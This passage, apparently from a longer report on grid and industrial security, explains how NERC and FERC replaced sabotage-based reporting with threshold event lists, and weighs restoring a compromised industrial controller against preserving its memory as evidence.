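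NERC reported that the industry found identifying potential sabotage "difficult to do in real time". The drafting team gave a narrower reason in NERC's *Event Reporting*. It felt that it was "almost impossible to determine" without the police whether an act was sabotage or vandalism. Both are deliberate, so that difficulty is about motive. It doesn't show that companies can't tell an attack from a fault, although the industry's complaint covers that problem too. FERC recorded the team's view that any definition of sabotage would be "inherently subjective".

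The replacement is a list of events, most of them with measurable thresholds. These examples come from the third version, which took effect in British Columbia in October 2017:

| Event | Threshold for reporting | Does suspected intent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers lose power | 300 megawatts for 15 minutes at a large company, 200 at others | No |
| Generators stop | 2,000 megawatts within a minute on the eastern or western grid | No |
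| A control centre loses all monitoring | 30 minutes | No |
| Damaged equipment forces grid operators to act to avoid an emergency | Any such damage | No |
| A company's own equipment suffers damage | Any damage that someone caused deliberately, or may have | Yes |

The company must report an event within 24 hours of recognising that it meets the threshold, and it need not investigate before reporting. If the event happens at a weekend, the deadline is the end of the next business day, so an outage on Friday evening can go unreported until Monday.

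Seven grid operators objected that reporting happens after the event and so does nothing for reliable operation, and that the 24-hour deadline was too strict. They also pointed out that they act every day to avoid emergencies without knowing whether damaged equipment caused the problem. FERC replied that the deadline runs from when the event is recognized, that the form requires only limited information, and that a pattern of simple events can show that action is needed.

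The last point is the best argument for the change. Suppose ten companies each lose a control centre's monitoring for an hour in the same week, and each assumes a software fault. None would report it under a sabotage rule, but under the event list NERC receives ten reports and can look for a connection.

The list would also have encouraged a more careful note in Illinois in 2011 that reported the failed pump and the login without calling them an intrusion.

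Suspected intent still matters in the table's last row. A company that finds a leaking transformer must report the damage if it suspects a rifle shot, but may not have to if it suspects a worn seal, unless the leak causes one of the other events in the table. The rule requires only a suspicion about the cause, which a company can form within a day. NERC's separate standard for cyber incidents sets a one-hour deadline, which starts only when the company determines that a reportable incident has occurred.

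In January 2018, FERC approved a fourth version of NERC's event reporting standard in *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018). This version clarified who must report and at what threshold. NERC's *Event Reporting* (2023) is a draft of a fifth version.

### Restoring the system or keeping the evidence

Safety engineers and security investigators can still want opposite things in the first minutes of an incident. The engineer wants to return the process to a known state, perhaps by resetting or replacing a controller. The investigator wants to disconnect the controller from the network before an intruder reaches anything else, but otherwise leave it as it is, because its memory may hold the only trace of the intruder.

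Resetting a suspect controller may erase evidence and restore the weakness that let an intruder in. Leaving it running while somebody copies its memory may endanger people nearby. Disconnecting it may cut operators off from the only display that shows the level in a tank.

If people are in immediate danger, stopping has to come first, but a machine can be stopped without switching off its computer. The European Union requires manufacturers to build machines so that, after a normal stop, energy is cut to the actuators, the parts that move the machine. A robot arm can stand still without power while its controller stays on and keeps its memory.

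Suppose that the plant has stopped, that copying the memory delays the restart by an hour, and that a second shutdown would last a week, or 168 hours. If each lost hour costs the same, copying is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that second shutdown by more than

$$\frac{1}{168} \approx 0.6\%.$$

The plant's revenue doesn't matter, because it affects both sides equally. A reduction of that size is easy to believe after a safety controller has tripped for no known reason, but not after an everyday fault. A plant that had two faults a day and stopped for an hour after each to preserve evidence would lose about 30 days of production a year.

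Equipment is easier to disconnect if its designers have planned for it. A machine that meets the EU's rule on lost connections should remain safe when somebody unplugs its network cable. Operators of older machines can test whether theirs remain safe during planned maintenance. If an intruder is sending commands to a machine, disconnecting it is the quickest way to make it safe.

A system that can't stop needs another way to preserve evidence. Staff at a sewage station could switch the pump to a float switch or a spare controller, then remove the suspect controller with its power still on. An airline crew can't remove a computer in flight, and should reset it if the procedure calls for it, even if this destroys evidence. Airliners avoid much of this conflict between safety and evidence because a separate flight recorder stores data throughout the flight.

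Industrial plants can do the same by continuously sending their logs to a recorder outside the control network. CISA and its partners already recommend sending data out of that network without giving outside computers lasting access to the network. The recorder would miss anything held only in a controller's memory, so somebody would still have to copy that memory after an unexplained safety trip. After everyday faults, staff could reset the equipment immediately.
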